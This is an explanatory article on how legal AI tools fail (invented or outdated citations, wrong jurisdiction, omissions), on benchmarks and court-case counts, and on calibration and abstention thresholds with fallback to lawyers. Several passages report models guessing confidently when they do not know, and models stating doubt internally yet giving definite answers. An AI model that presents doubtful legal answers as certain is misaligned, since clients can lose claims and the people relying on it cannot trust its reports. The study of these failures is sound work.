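# Graceful failure in legal AI: detecting wrong analysis and falling back to human lawyers

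## What automated legal analysis is and what it means to fail gracefully

Automated legal analysis is the use of software to work out what the law means for a given set of facts. Most of this software now runs on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It researches points of law, reviews contracts for missing or risky terms, drafts letters and court filings, and answers legal questions from the public. Some of what it produces is wrong. A system fails gracefully when someone notices the error, its harm stays contained, and a reduced but safe service continues. The fallback is the procedure that takes over when an answer is missing or doubtful, and in law it usually ends with a human lawyer.

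Lawyers now use these tools routinely. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 47% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least three times a week, up from 27% a year earlier. In figures published by NY Daily Record (2026), legal research was the most common use at 80%, ahead of document review at 74% and summaries at 73%. The public uses the tools too, often with nobody at hand to check the answers. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by the legal software company Clio in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% would ask AI before contacting a lawyer.

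### How a legal tool produces an answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It learned those likelihoods from a large body of text that ends at a cutoff date. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) stress in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that such a model generates text and has no store of verified authorities behind it. A case name that fits the pattern of real ones is a likely continuation whether or not the case exists.

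Makers of legal tools therefore add retrieval. The software splits statutes and judgments into passages and turns each passage, as well as the user's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model the question and the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the model writes an answer that cites those passages.

Retrieval makes models invent less, but de Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that it has mostly changed how they fail. Models without retrieval made up entire citations, while those with it tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. A section that is no longer in force can match a question as well as the current one, because similarity in meaning doesn't depend on legal force. Amending acts also typically give only the new wording, so the law on a given date is the product of a chain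 of changes.

De Martim's argument is theoretical, but experiments suggest the same. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) assembled 312 expert-checked questions on German statutes whose answers depend on a date, and tested five models on them. Without retrieval, the models did badly on law that had changed after their training cutoff. Retrieval helped substantially when the software first extracted the date of the facts and then searched only the versions in force on that date. Open web search helped unevenly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also cites work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers.

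A citation gives the location of a legal source. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Anyone checking a citation has to confirm that the case exists at that location, that its holding (the point of law the court decided) supports the argument, and that it still applies to the facts at hand. A lookup can confirm that the case exists, but the other two checks require reading.

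### An invented example: nine days left

In this invented example, a shop owner asks her law firm's online assistant whether she can still sue a builder over damage to her premises. The damage happened nine days short of two years ago. The limitation period, the time the law allows for bringing a claim, used to be three years, but the legislature has since cut it to two, and the shorter period governs her claim. The assistant retrieves the old section and answers that she has a year and nine days left. She actually has only nine days, after which she loses the claim, however strong it is.

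The scenario is plausible, and Restrepo and colleagues include a similar one among their hypothetical failures, in which a law firm's chatbot gives clients wrong information about limitation periods. Making the assistant always use the newest text would not be enough. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version that governs generally depends on when the legally relevant events occurred, though there are exceptions. One of the German test questions concerns a driver whose blood sample the police ordered in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful, but a rule allowing it came into effect that August, so a tool that applied current law would get the case wrong.

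### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for such events long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which are often conflated in ordinary speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

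In the example, the fault is the old section, which the database does not mark as replaced by a later act. The fault stays dormant until someone asks about that section. The three-year period then enters a draft answer as an error, which is latent until it is detected. The failure occurs only when the answer reaches the client. Checks on a draft take place after the error and before the failure.

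Whether a wrong answer is a failure of the system depends on what the system includes. When a component fails, that is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If the assistant is part of a law firm, its wrong answer is a fault inside the firm, and the firm still gives correct advice if a lawyer catches it. If the shop owner puts the same question to a public chatbot at home, the chatbot is not part of a larger system, and she is left with a wrong answer.

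Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish signalled failures, where a detector warns the user, from unsignalled ones. The detector can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

| Term | Behaviour | What it would mean in a legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-fast | Reports a likely problem at once and stops | Halts when a retrieved section carries no in-force date |
| Fail-silent | Delivers correct service or none at all | Gives the right deadline or gives no deadline |
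| Brittle | Works well up to a limit, then collapses | Handles settled questions and invents authority on unsettled ones |
| Graceful degradation | Carries on at a reduced level | Withholds the deadline but supplies the statute and a lawyer |

In engineering, a "fail-silent" system never delivers a wrong result, though the term is easy to misread as failing without warning. A language model on its own is not fail-silent, because it can keep producing text when its knowledge runs out.

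### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

A crashed server shows an error page, but a legal tool produces a well-organised paragraph with a citation whether its analysis is right or wrong. In another of the questions that Prior and colleagues used, a German tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease, and the landlord replies that the law requires a letter signed by hand. The law did require one until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. An answer in the landlord's favour would therefore be wrong, although the same analysis would have been sound eight weeks earlier.

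Looking up the source may not expose the mistake. Davies points out that a reader can find the case on a court's website and feel reassured, when only a closer reading would show whether the judge held what the chatbot claims. The case may also come from the wrong jurisdiction, such as a Tennessee ruling offered to someone facing a charge in Kansas. Even an accurate summary can mislead. Davies imagines a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot points her to the relevant clause, but a lawyer would also ask how she responded to the supplier when she learned the goods would be late, which she never thought to mention.

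A long run of good text makes a later error more dangerous, because it builds trust. Restrepo and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next. Given a prompt that mixes plain facts with an unsettled legal question, their model produces two neutral statements, then six pieces of correct analysis, then a fabrication. They chose the numbers for each type of content themselves, and real systems have many layers, so the calculation shows a possible mechanism but not how common it is. Their warning about spot checks holds regardless of the calculation, because a lawyer who finds the first paragraphs accurate has learned little about whether a later citation is correct.

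The harm can also take time to appear. Nothing visible happens when a limitation period expires, so the client finds out only when the other side raises it, which may be many months after she acted on the advice.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first famous failure of AI in legal research arose in a dispute about a limitation period. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. More than eleven months later, the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, an air-travel treaty.

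According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had tolled, or paused, the limitations period. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. It first gave him a general answer that cited no cases, then made up cases when he asked for them. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, the names of three real judges and the citation 925 F.3d 1339, which belongs to a different decision. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", though he acknowledged that the invented opinions had some surface traits of real ones.

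A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the authorities. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. By then Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it, but he said nothing. He first acknowledged the fabrications on 25 May, 71 days after Avianca's warning. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported that the two lawyers and their firm were ordered to pay a $5,000 penalty and write to each judge falsely named as the author of one of the six invented opinions.

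Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" had the lawyers come clean soon after Avianca's brief or the court's April orders. He punished them mainly for their conduct in those weeks, which a better language model would not have fixed. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* observed that every month another attorney still finds an AI error in a court filing.

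### Four tests of a graceful failure

A legal tool is usually a decision-support system, which means a person uses its output to decide what to do. Such a system fails gracefully if the failure passes four tests.

1. Someone notices the error before anyone relies on it.
2. The harm stays contained. The error does not spread to other documents or other clients, and it does not lead to a step that nobody can undo.
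3. A competent person can take over in time. That person needs to know the area of law, have the file, and have enough days left to act.
4. The record allows correction. It shows which sources the system retrieved and in what version, what it answered, and who received the answer.

In *Mata*, notice came too late, because the opponent found the problem after the filing. The case also shows that the human in charge may not be competent. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his own side described the federal bankruptcy question as completely unfamiliar to him. Only the record was adequate, because his prompt history survived and the judge could trace how each request for more cases had produced more invented ones.

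According to *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), users can notice an error only if they can see that the AI has made a consequential choice and have enough context to judge it. In the shop owner's case, that choice is which version of the statute to use. The answer has to give the version as well as the date for a lawyer to see the choice and question it.

Software can also detect a problem and still fail to hand the case to a lawyer. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tested models that pick from a fixed list of actions, one of which passes the request to another service or a more capable model. Models that recognised a case correctly did not always choose this fallback when the rules required it. These were not legal tools, but a legal assistant that routes questions the same way could have the same weakness.

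A legal assistant that stops when in doubt can still cause harm, because limitation periods keep running. Many other machines can stop safely, as when a train halts at a failed signal and is only delayed. A legal assistant can therefore be fail-silent, meaning that it produces nothing when it cannot produce a correct result, without being fail-safe, which Avižienis and colleagues define as having only failures with minor consequences. Suppose the assistant detects that its version of the statute is doubtful and displays only a notice that it cannot answer. The shop owner assumes this is a technical hitch and tries again two weeks later. By then the deadline has passed and she has lost her claim, as she would have if she had relied on a wrong date.

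The failure can be ungraceful even if no one acts in bad faith. The assistant's answer links to the old section. A lawyer opens the link, sees the three-year limit, and approves the answer. The client spends the next five months collecting invoices and photographs, the firm files the claim, and the builder's lawyers plead the two-year limit. The firm kept no record of which version of the section the assistant had retrieved, so it cannot tell who else received the same advice.

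When the assistant fails gracefully, it still retrieves the wrong section, but a check compares that section with a list of amendments, finds a later act, and withholds the deadline. The client sees a message that her time to file may run out as early as Friday of next week and that a lawyer will call her today. The lawyer receives the date of the damage, both versions of the section, and the open question of whether the shorter period covers this claim. She confirms on Thursday that it does and files the claim the following Tuesday, with three days to spare. If the shorter period had not applied, the firm would have spent an hour of the lawyer's time on a false alarm. The firm finds in its log that four other clients received the three-year answer before the check was in place, and it writes to each of them.

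## How legal analysis by AI goes wrong, and how often

The shop owner's deadline was wrong because it came from outdated law. An automated legal answer can go wrong in at least eight other ways, several of them harder to notice than an invented case.

### Nine types of error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five types. A non-existent citation leads to no case at all. In a Nevada federal court in 2025, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which does not exist. With a mismatched case name, the name belongs to one case and the location to another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a ruling from New York. (Westlaw is a subscription database of law run by Thomson Reuters.)

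In a wrong page reference, the case is right but the cited page does not support the point. Liu and colleagues made an artificial example by changing a citation from page 514 of a decision to page 511. Page references can matter in court, and one Ohio federal court has warned that it will disregard case citations that lack them. In a misquotation, the quoted words do not appear in the source. The plaintiff in a case against the games company Take-Two attributed to the Supreme Court a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves", but the decision he cited does not contain that sentence.

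A misstated holding is more serious because it changes what the law appears to be. One defence lawyer told a court that *Blackwell v. Eskin* requires a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The case is real but does not address that question. Leading models also have trouble catching this type of error. In tests reported in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), they accepted 40–63% of citations to an authority that discussed the right topic but made a different point.

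Outdated law includes repealed statutes and overruled cases. The current text can also be the wrong law for an older case, as with the German driver's blood sample. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court refused a woman her late sister's lump sum from the social security fund because the statute did not list siblings. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that applies the current text gets the case wrong. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes on 13 models with downloadable weights. They gave each model the correct section in the wrong version, a difference that a grader who compared only section numbers would have missed. The score fell by 0.45 points out of 10 where the rule itself had changed, and did not fall where only the wording had changed.

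AI tools can also cite law from the wrong jurisdiction. A speaker quoted by ABA Journal warned that a tool might offer case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso, although both are in Texas, or cite federal law where state law governs.

Legal AI tools sometimes go wrong by accepting a false premise in the user's question. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" The general rule gives 30 days, but the period is 60 when a federal agency is a party, so a tool that replies "yes" would confirm the user's mistake.

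The ninth type of error is omitting an authority. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of legal research products, included a question about the law of all 50 states. One product returned an incomplete summary of a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law.

### What a reader can see

An error of commission is a false statement in the output, and an error of omission is something missing from it. The reply to the veteran contains both, because it states a wrong deadline and leaves out the provision that sets the right one. A reader can check a false statement against its source, but a missing authority gives them nothing to check.

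| Error | Can a reader see it in the output? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No | Looking up the citation |
| Mismatched case name | No | Comparing the name with the case at that location |
| Wrong page reference | No | Opening the cited page |
| Misquotation | No | Searching the decision for the quoted words |
| Misstated holding | No | Reading the decision |
| Outdated law | Rarely | A citator, or the statute's amendment history |
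| Wrong jurisdiction | Often, from the name of the court | Knowing whose law governs |
| Accepted false premise | Only next to the question | Checking what the question assumes |
| Omitted authority | No | Separate research |

Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a type of error that looking up the cited cases would not find, even in a citator, a service that records whether later decisions have overruled or weakened a case. The error is an argument that subtly hurts the client. It may concede a point unnecessarily or drop a strong argument from an earlier filing, and every case it cites may still be real and correctly described. Hicks's remedy is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

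### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether newer models invent fewer citations. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The researchers then looked up the resulting citations, more than 8,000, in Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the cited location.

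About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations failed the test. The failure rate fell to 1.23% with the best release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are lower bounds on citation error, because a real case passed the test even if it was cited for something it never held.

Even when few citations are false, many documents can contain one. If each citation has the same independent chance *p* of being false, a document with *n* citations contains at least one false citation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a brief with 20 citations, that is 22% at the mid-2024 rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more documents clean, but Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. They also found that newer models choose more obscure cases, which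 take longer to verify. Other courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o model with the most varied choices.

GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the best models of late 2026 do far better on the nearest comparable test. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked models about Thai statutes without letting them search, Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections and Gemini 4 Argon cited 3,692. Each invented only one, a rate below 0.03%. These rates may not carry over to case law. Statute sections are numbered in sequence, so a wrong guess will often match a real section, while a wrong guess at the volume and page of a law report is less likely to match the case name cited with it.

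### How often the answer is wrong

The most quoted error rates for specialist tools are now out of date. In May 2024, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reported that legal research tools hallucinated on at least one query in six. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, the published article by Varun Magesh and colleagues gives a range of 17% to 33%. The tools were commercial products with retrieval, and vendors had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. For comparison, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a rate of at least 58% for the general-purpose models of the time.

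The 17% and the 6.57% for GPT-5.1 are not comparable because Magesh and colleagues counted answers, including those whose sources were real but did not support them, while Liu and colleagues counted individual citations and only the crudest faults.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared AI tools with lawyers doing the same work, which the Stanford study had not done. In July 2025 it put 200 questions on US law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Practising lawyers had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

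The products scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, at 80%, was level with the specialist products. Overall marks, which also covered the quality of sources and presentation, ranged from 74% to 78% for the AI products, against 69% for the lawyers. The AI products outscored the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions. However, fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero, and Vals AI suspects that their short answers lost marks for omitting elements of the reference answers. Scores fell by 14 points on average on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

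Vendors could withdraw their products from the study before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same company, sets a much harder standard. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions on US law, and each question took about four attorney-hours. Each came with a checklist of about nine items that a correct answer must contain. The models could search the web and case law for up to three hours. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item and all its citations checked out.

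The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, and the weakest on 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available credit, so most of its failed answers were nearly right. The Vals study allowed partial marks, and the new questions were written around unfamiliar facts to make them hard to answer from memory, so these pass rates don't show that legal research by AI got worse after that study.

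This benchmark has the best evidence on omissions. Across all 13 models, answers missed at least one of the most important checklist items on 29.5% of questions. That figure includes both omissions and wrong conclusions. Answers could also fail by leaving out a specific statute or controlling case, which many of the less important items required. By comparison, only 4.3% of answers met every item but failed because a cited link was invalid or led to something else.

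Search helped a great deal. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of only 8.7%. More searching did not reliably help, though. One model made 112 tool calls per question and had a pass rate of 15.5%. Questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities were the hardest. Pass rates also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law.

Some of the measured failures may be grading errors. A language model graded the answers, and its pass-or-fail verdicts matched those of a majority of attorneys 86.7% of the time. The attorneys' own agreement rate was only slightly higher, at 87.9%, so even grading by lawyers would not give an exact error rate.

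The 13 models were all released between February and June 2026, and newer ones have come out since. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which covers short legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56% on 1 October. In the Thai benchmark, the best of 33 models scored 7.78 out of 10 on a bar examiners' scale, even though it could search the law in force on the right date. So the newest models can avoid invented sections almost entirely and still lose marks for their legal analysis.

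Companies that sell legal AI also publish evaluations. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, grades complete assignments and fails any that misses a single requirement. Hicks reports that in another Harvey test, of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that a checklist of yes-or-no items can hide failures that an experienced attorney would spot in the finished work. Its own test, CoCoBench, includes tasks such as writing a memo to a client facing an antitrust complaint. Both companies have an interest in how their tests come out, which also makes the failures they admit to believable.

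### What the court cases count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a case only when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on such material. Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

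The database's total does not measure how often AI gets the law wrong, although news reports often treat it that way. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings AI helped to write, and nobody does. The count of errors is also incomplete, because an error enters the database only if someone notices it after filing and a judge then writes about it. The database therefore seldom includes mistakes in contracts, letters and private advice.

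The database is also skewed towards errors that are easy to prove. Of 50 consecutive entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026, 47 involve fabricated material, 17 involve a misrepresented source, and only two involve overturned case law. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem of hallucinated citations "shows no sign of abating". *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the same court as saying that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law.

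It is also unclear whether cases are still increasing. In July 2026, Langham (2026) described a "rapid acceleration" in US cases, from 524 in 2025 to 668 in less than seven months of 2026. But Robert's quarterly figures, which cover all countries, fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Both can be true if cases peaked around the start of the year. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and the near-absence of invented sections in the Thai test fits that explanation. But the count would also fall if fabrications gave way to subtler errors that courts miss.

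The database also does not show which lawyers make the most mistakes. When Stanford CIS analysed 114 US cases from it, 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. Such firms may make more errors, or they may have fewer colleagues to catch an error before it reaches a judge. Paying for a specialist legal database does not remove the risk. *Commit or Abstain?* gives the example of filings that a federal court examined in October 2026. Their author had relied on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions and admitted not checking them.

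### Judging each claim by its authority

The studies count different things, and a test for invented cases gives full marks to an answer that applies a real rule to the wrong facts. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose to judge legal answers by what they call legal warrant, a relation between a claim, the authority offered for it, and the context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A claim has warrant if its authority meets five conditions:

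1. It exists.
2. It applies in this context.
3. It is current for the relevant date.
4. It has the status the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not appear as binding law.
5. It supports the claim.

The test covers only claims that, if false, could change what the user does. A deadline is the clearest example.

The veteran's question shows how this differs from a citation check. Suppose the tool answers "yes, 30 days" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule exists, is current, and concerns the deadline for civil appeals. It contains the words "30 days", so a program that compares the answer with its source may find a match. But the rule does not apply when the opponent is a federal agency, so it does not support the answer. If the veteran had lost to a private company, the same answer and citation could have been correct.

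A source can also support a claim only partly. The rule fully supports the statement that ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days, but only partly supports "your appeal is due in 30 days". A bold argument for changing the law can be warranted too, if the answer presents it as an argument and discloses the authorities against it. Taranukhin and Shwartz use different labels for a source that contradicts the claim, a source that is silent on it, and a point of unsettled law. They judge as a separate question whether the tool should have answered, asked for missing facts or declined, so that a tool cannot score well by refusing everything.

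So far this is a proposal with a small demonstration. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six test questions and three answers to each by hand, then labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. Some answers cited a real source on the right topic but still lacked warrant, which shows that the labels can identify a problem that a citation check misses. They did not test a working product, so the demonstration does not provide an error rate.

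Using the method at scale would be expensive, because someone with legal training has to confirm which claims matter and what each source supports. A language model could suggest labels, but Taranukhin and Shwartz would still have experts confirm them for high-risk claims, since automated judges tend to make the same mistakes as the systems they grade. The method also catches only some omissions. It catches the missing 60-day provision because that provision defeats a claim in the answer. But if the answer never mentions a defence, there is no related claim to check, so a grader will miss the omission unless an expert has listed the defence in advance.

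## When the system should decline to answer

The best model in *Legal Research Bench* failed more than half of the questions, so a legal tool that always answers will regularly be wrong. It can do less harm by abstaining, which means declining to answer when its evidence is too weak. When it abstains, the tool can still ask the user for a missing date, or answer the settled part of a question and leave the rest to a lawyer. However, a cautious tool also withholds some correct answers.

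Suppose a tool produces 100 answers and accurately estimates the probability that each is correct: 98% for 50 of them, 85% for 30, and 50% for the other 20. The expected results depend on the minimum probability required to release an answer.

| Release rule | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Release at 80% or more | 80 | 5.5 | 10 |
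| Release at 90% or more | 50 | 1 | 35.5 |

The 80% threshold prevents ten errors and withholds ten right answers. Raising it to 90% prevents only 4.5 more errors and withholds another 25.5 right answers.

### Calibration

The table depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, when a calibrated legal tool states 80% confidence in its answers, 80% of those answers are right.

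A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester groups answers by stated confidence, often into ten bands, and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

If a tool gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers at 70% confidence and gets 28 right (70%), its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

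A calibrated tool can still be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The tool in the table is right on 84.5 of its 100 answers. If it gave every answer 84.5% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell the doubtful answers from the safe ones. Its confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Testers measure this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

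### The release threshold

How sure the tool should be depends on how much an error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct, and let a released error cost as much as *k* reviews by a lawyer. Releasing the answer costs *k*(1 − *p*) on average. Sending it to a lawyer costs 1, if the lawyer always gets it right. Releasing is cheaper when *k*(1 − *p*) < 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

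The threshold is 0.8 if an error is as bad as five reviews and 0.9 if it is as bad as ten. The figures in the table are consistent with these thresholds. At *k* = 5, the total loss is equivalent to 77.5 reviews if the system releases everything, 47.5 under the 80% rule and 55 under the 90% rule. At *k* = 10, the losses are 155, 75 and 60, so the 90% rule is better.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a tool reports 95% on answers that are right 70% of the time, the rule releases them at *k* = 5. The average loss is then equivalent to 1.5 reviews per answer, compared with 1 if a lawyer had handled each. Lawyers also make mistakes and have limited hours, and both change the threshold.

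The rule is hard to apply when the stakes are high. If a missed limitation period costs a client as much as 200 reviews, the tool should answer only when it has at least a 99.5% chance of being right. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 checked answers in a row without a mistake. Few firms will have that many for one kind of deadline, so in practice a lawyer should confirm every deadline.

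### Why models guess

Developers have mostly trained language models to do the opposite of what the rule requires. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns from a large body of text and has to memorise any fact that follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Case citations are similar, because a case's name doesn't predict its volume and page.

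The second stage is meant to make the model helpful and truthful, but most of the usual tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

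According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who grade answers during training also add to the problem. They often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Post-training can also worsen calibration. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

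Their remedy is to penalise mistakes and tell the model the penalty. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. This rule is equivalent to the release threshold. In the cost version, a right answer costs 0, a review costs 1 and an error costs *k*. Treating costs as negative points and adding one point to every outcome gives scores of 1, 0 and −(*k* − 1), so a penalty of 9 corresponds to *k* = 10.

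*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how badly models abstained at the time, testing 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and some asked about events after the model's training. Others left out a necessary fact. One asked how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but didn't give the dog's weight. A client does the same if she asks whether she can still sue but doesn't give the date of the damage.

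In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer and almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning cut abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but did not abstain when it wasn't. The failure is therefore partly in behaviour rather than knowledge, which would make it easier to fix. A carefully written instruction did raise abstention in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

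### How often current models guess

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in law and other fields by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, provides better evidence on current models. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer.

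Models vary widely in how often they guess. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly than any other model, but it guesses far more often than those two.

The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 can be calculated from its other published scores. At maximum effort, the model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It was therefore wrong on about 12% and gave partial answers or none on the other 9%, so its guessing rate is roughly 57%. Users will see few errors from such a model overall, but the fact that it gives an answer is weak evidence that it knows the answer.

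When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Models have since improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. Those two figures are not comparable with current ones, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. The net score is lenient by legal standards because a wrong answer loses only as much as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above 50%. That threshold would be right for a legal system if a released error cost only as much as two reviews.

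### A test with the right holding removed

A lawyer looking for support for an argument may find several cases that come close but none that fits. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* reported an experiment by M. Mikail Demir of the University at Albany on what models do in that position. Demir started from CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with the cited case's holding in parentheses. Each CaseHOLD item blanks out that holding and lists five options, the one the judge wrote and four similarly worded holdings from other citations.

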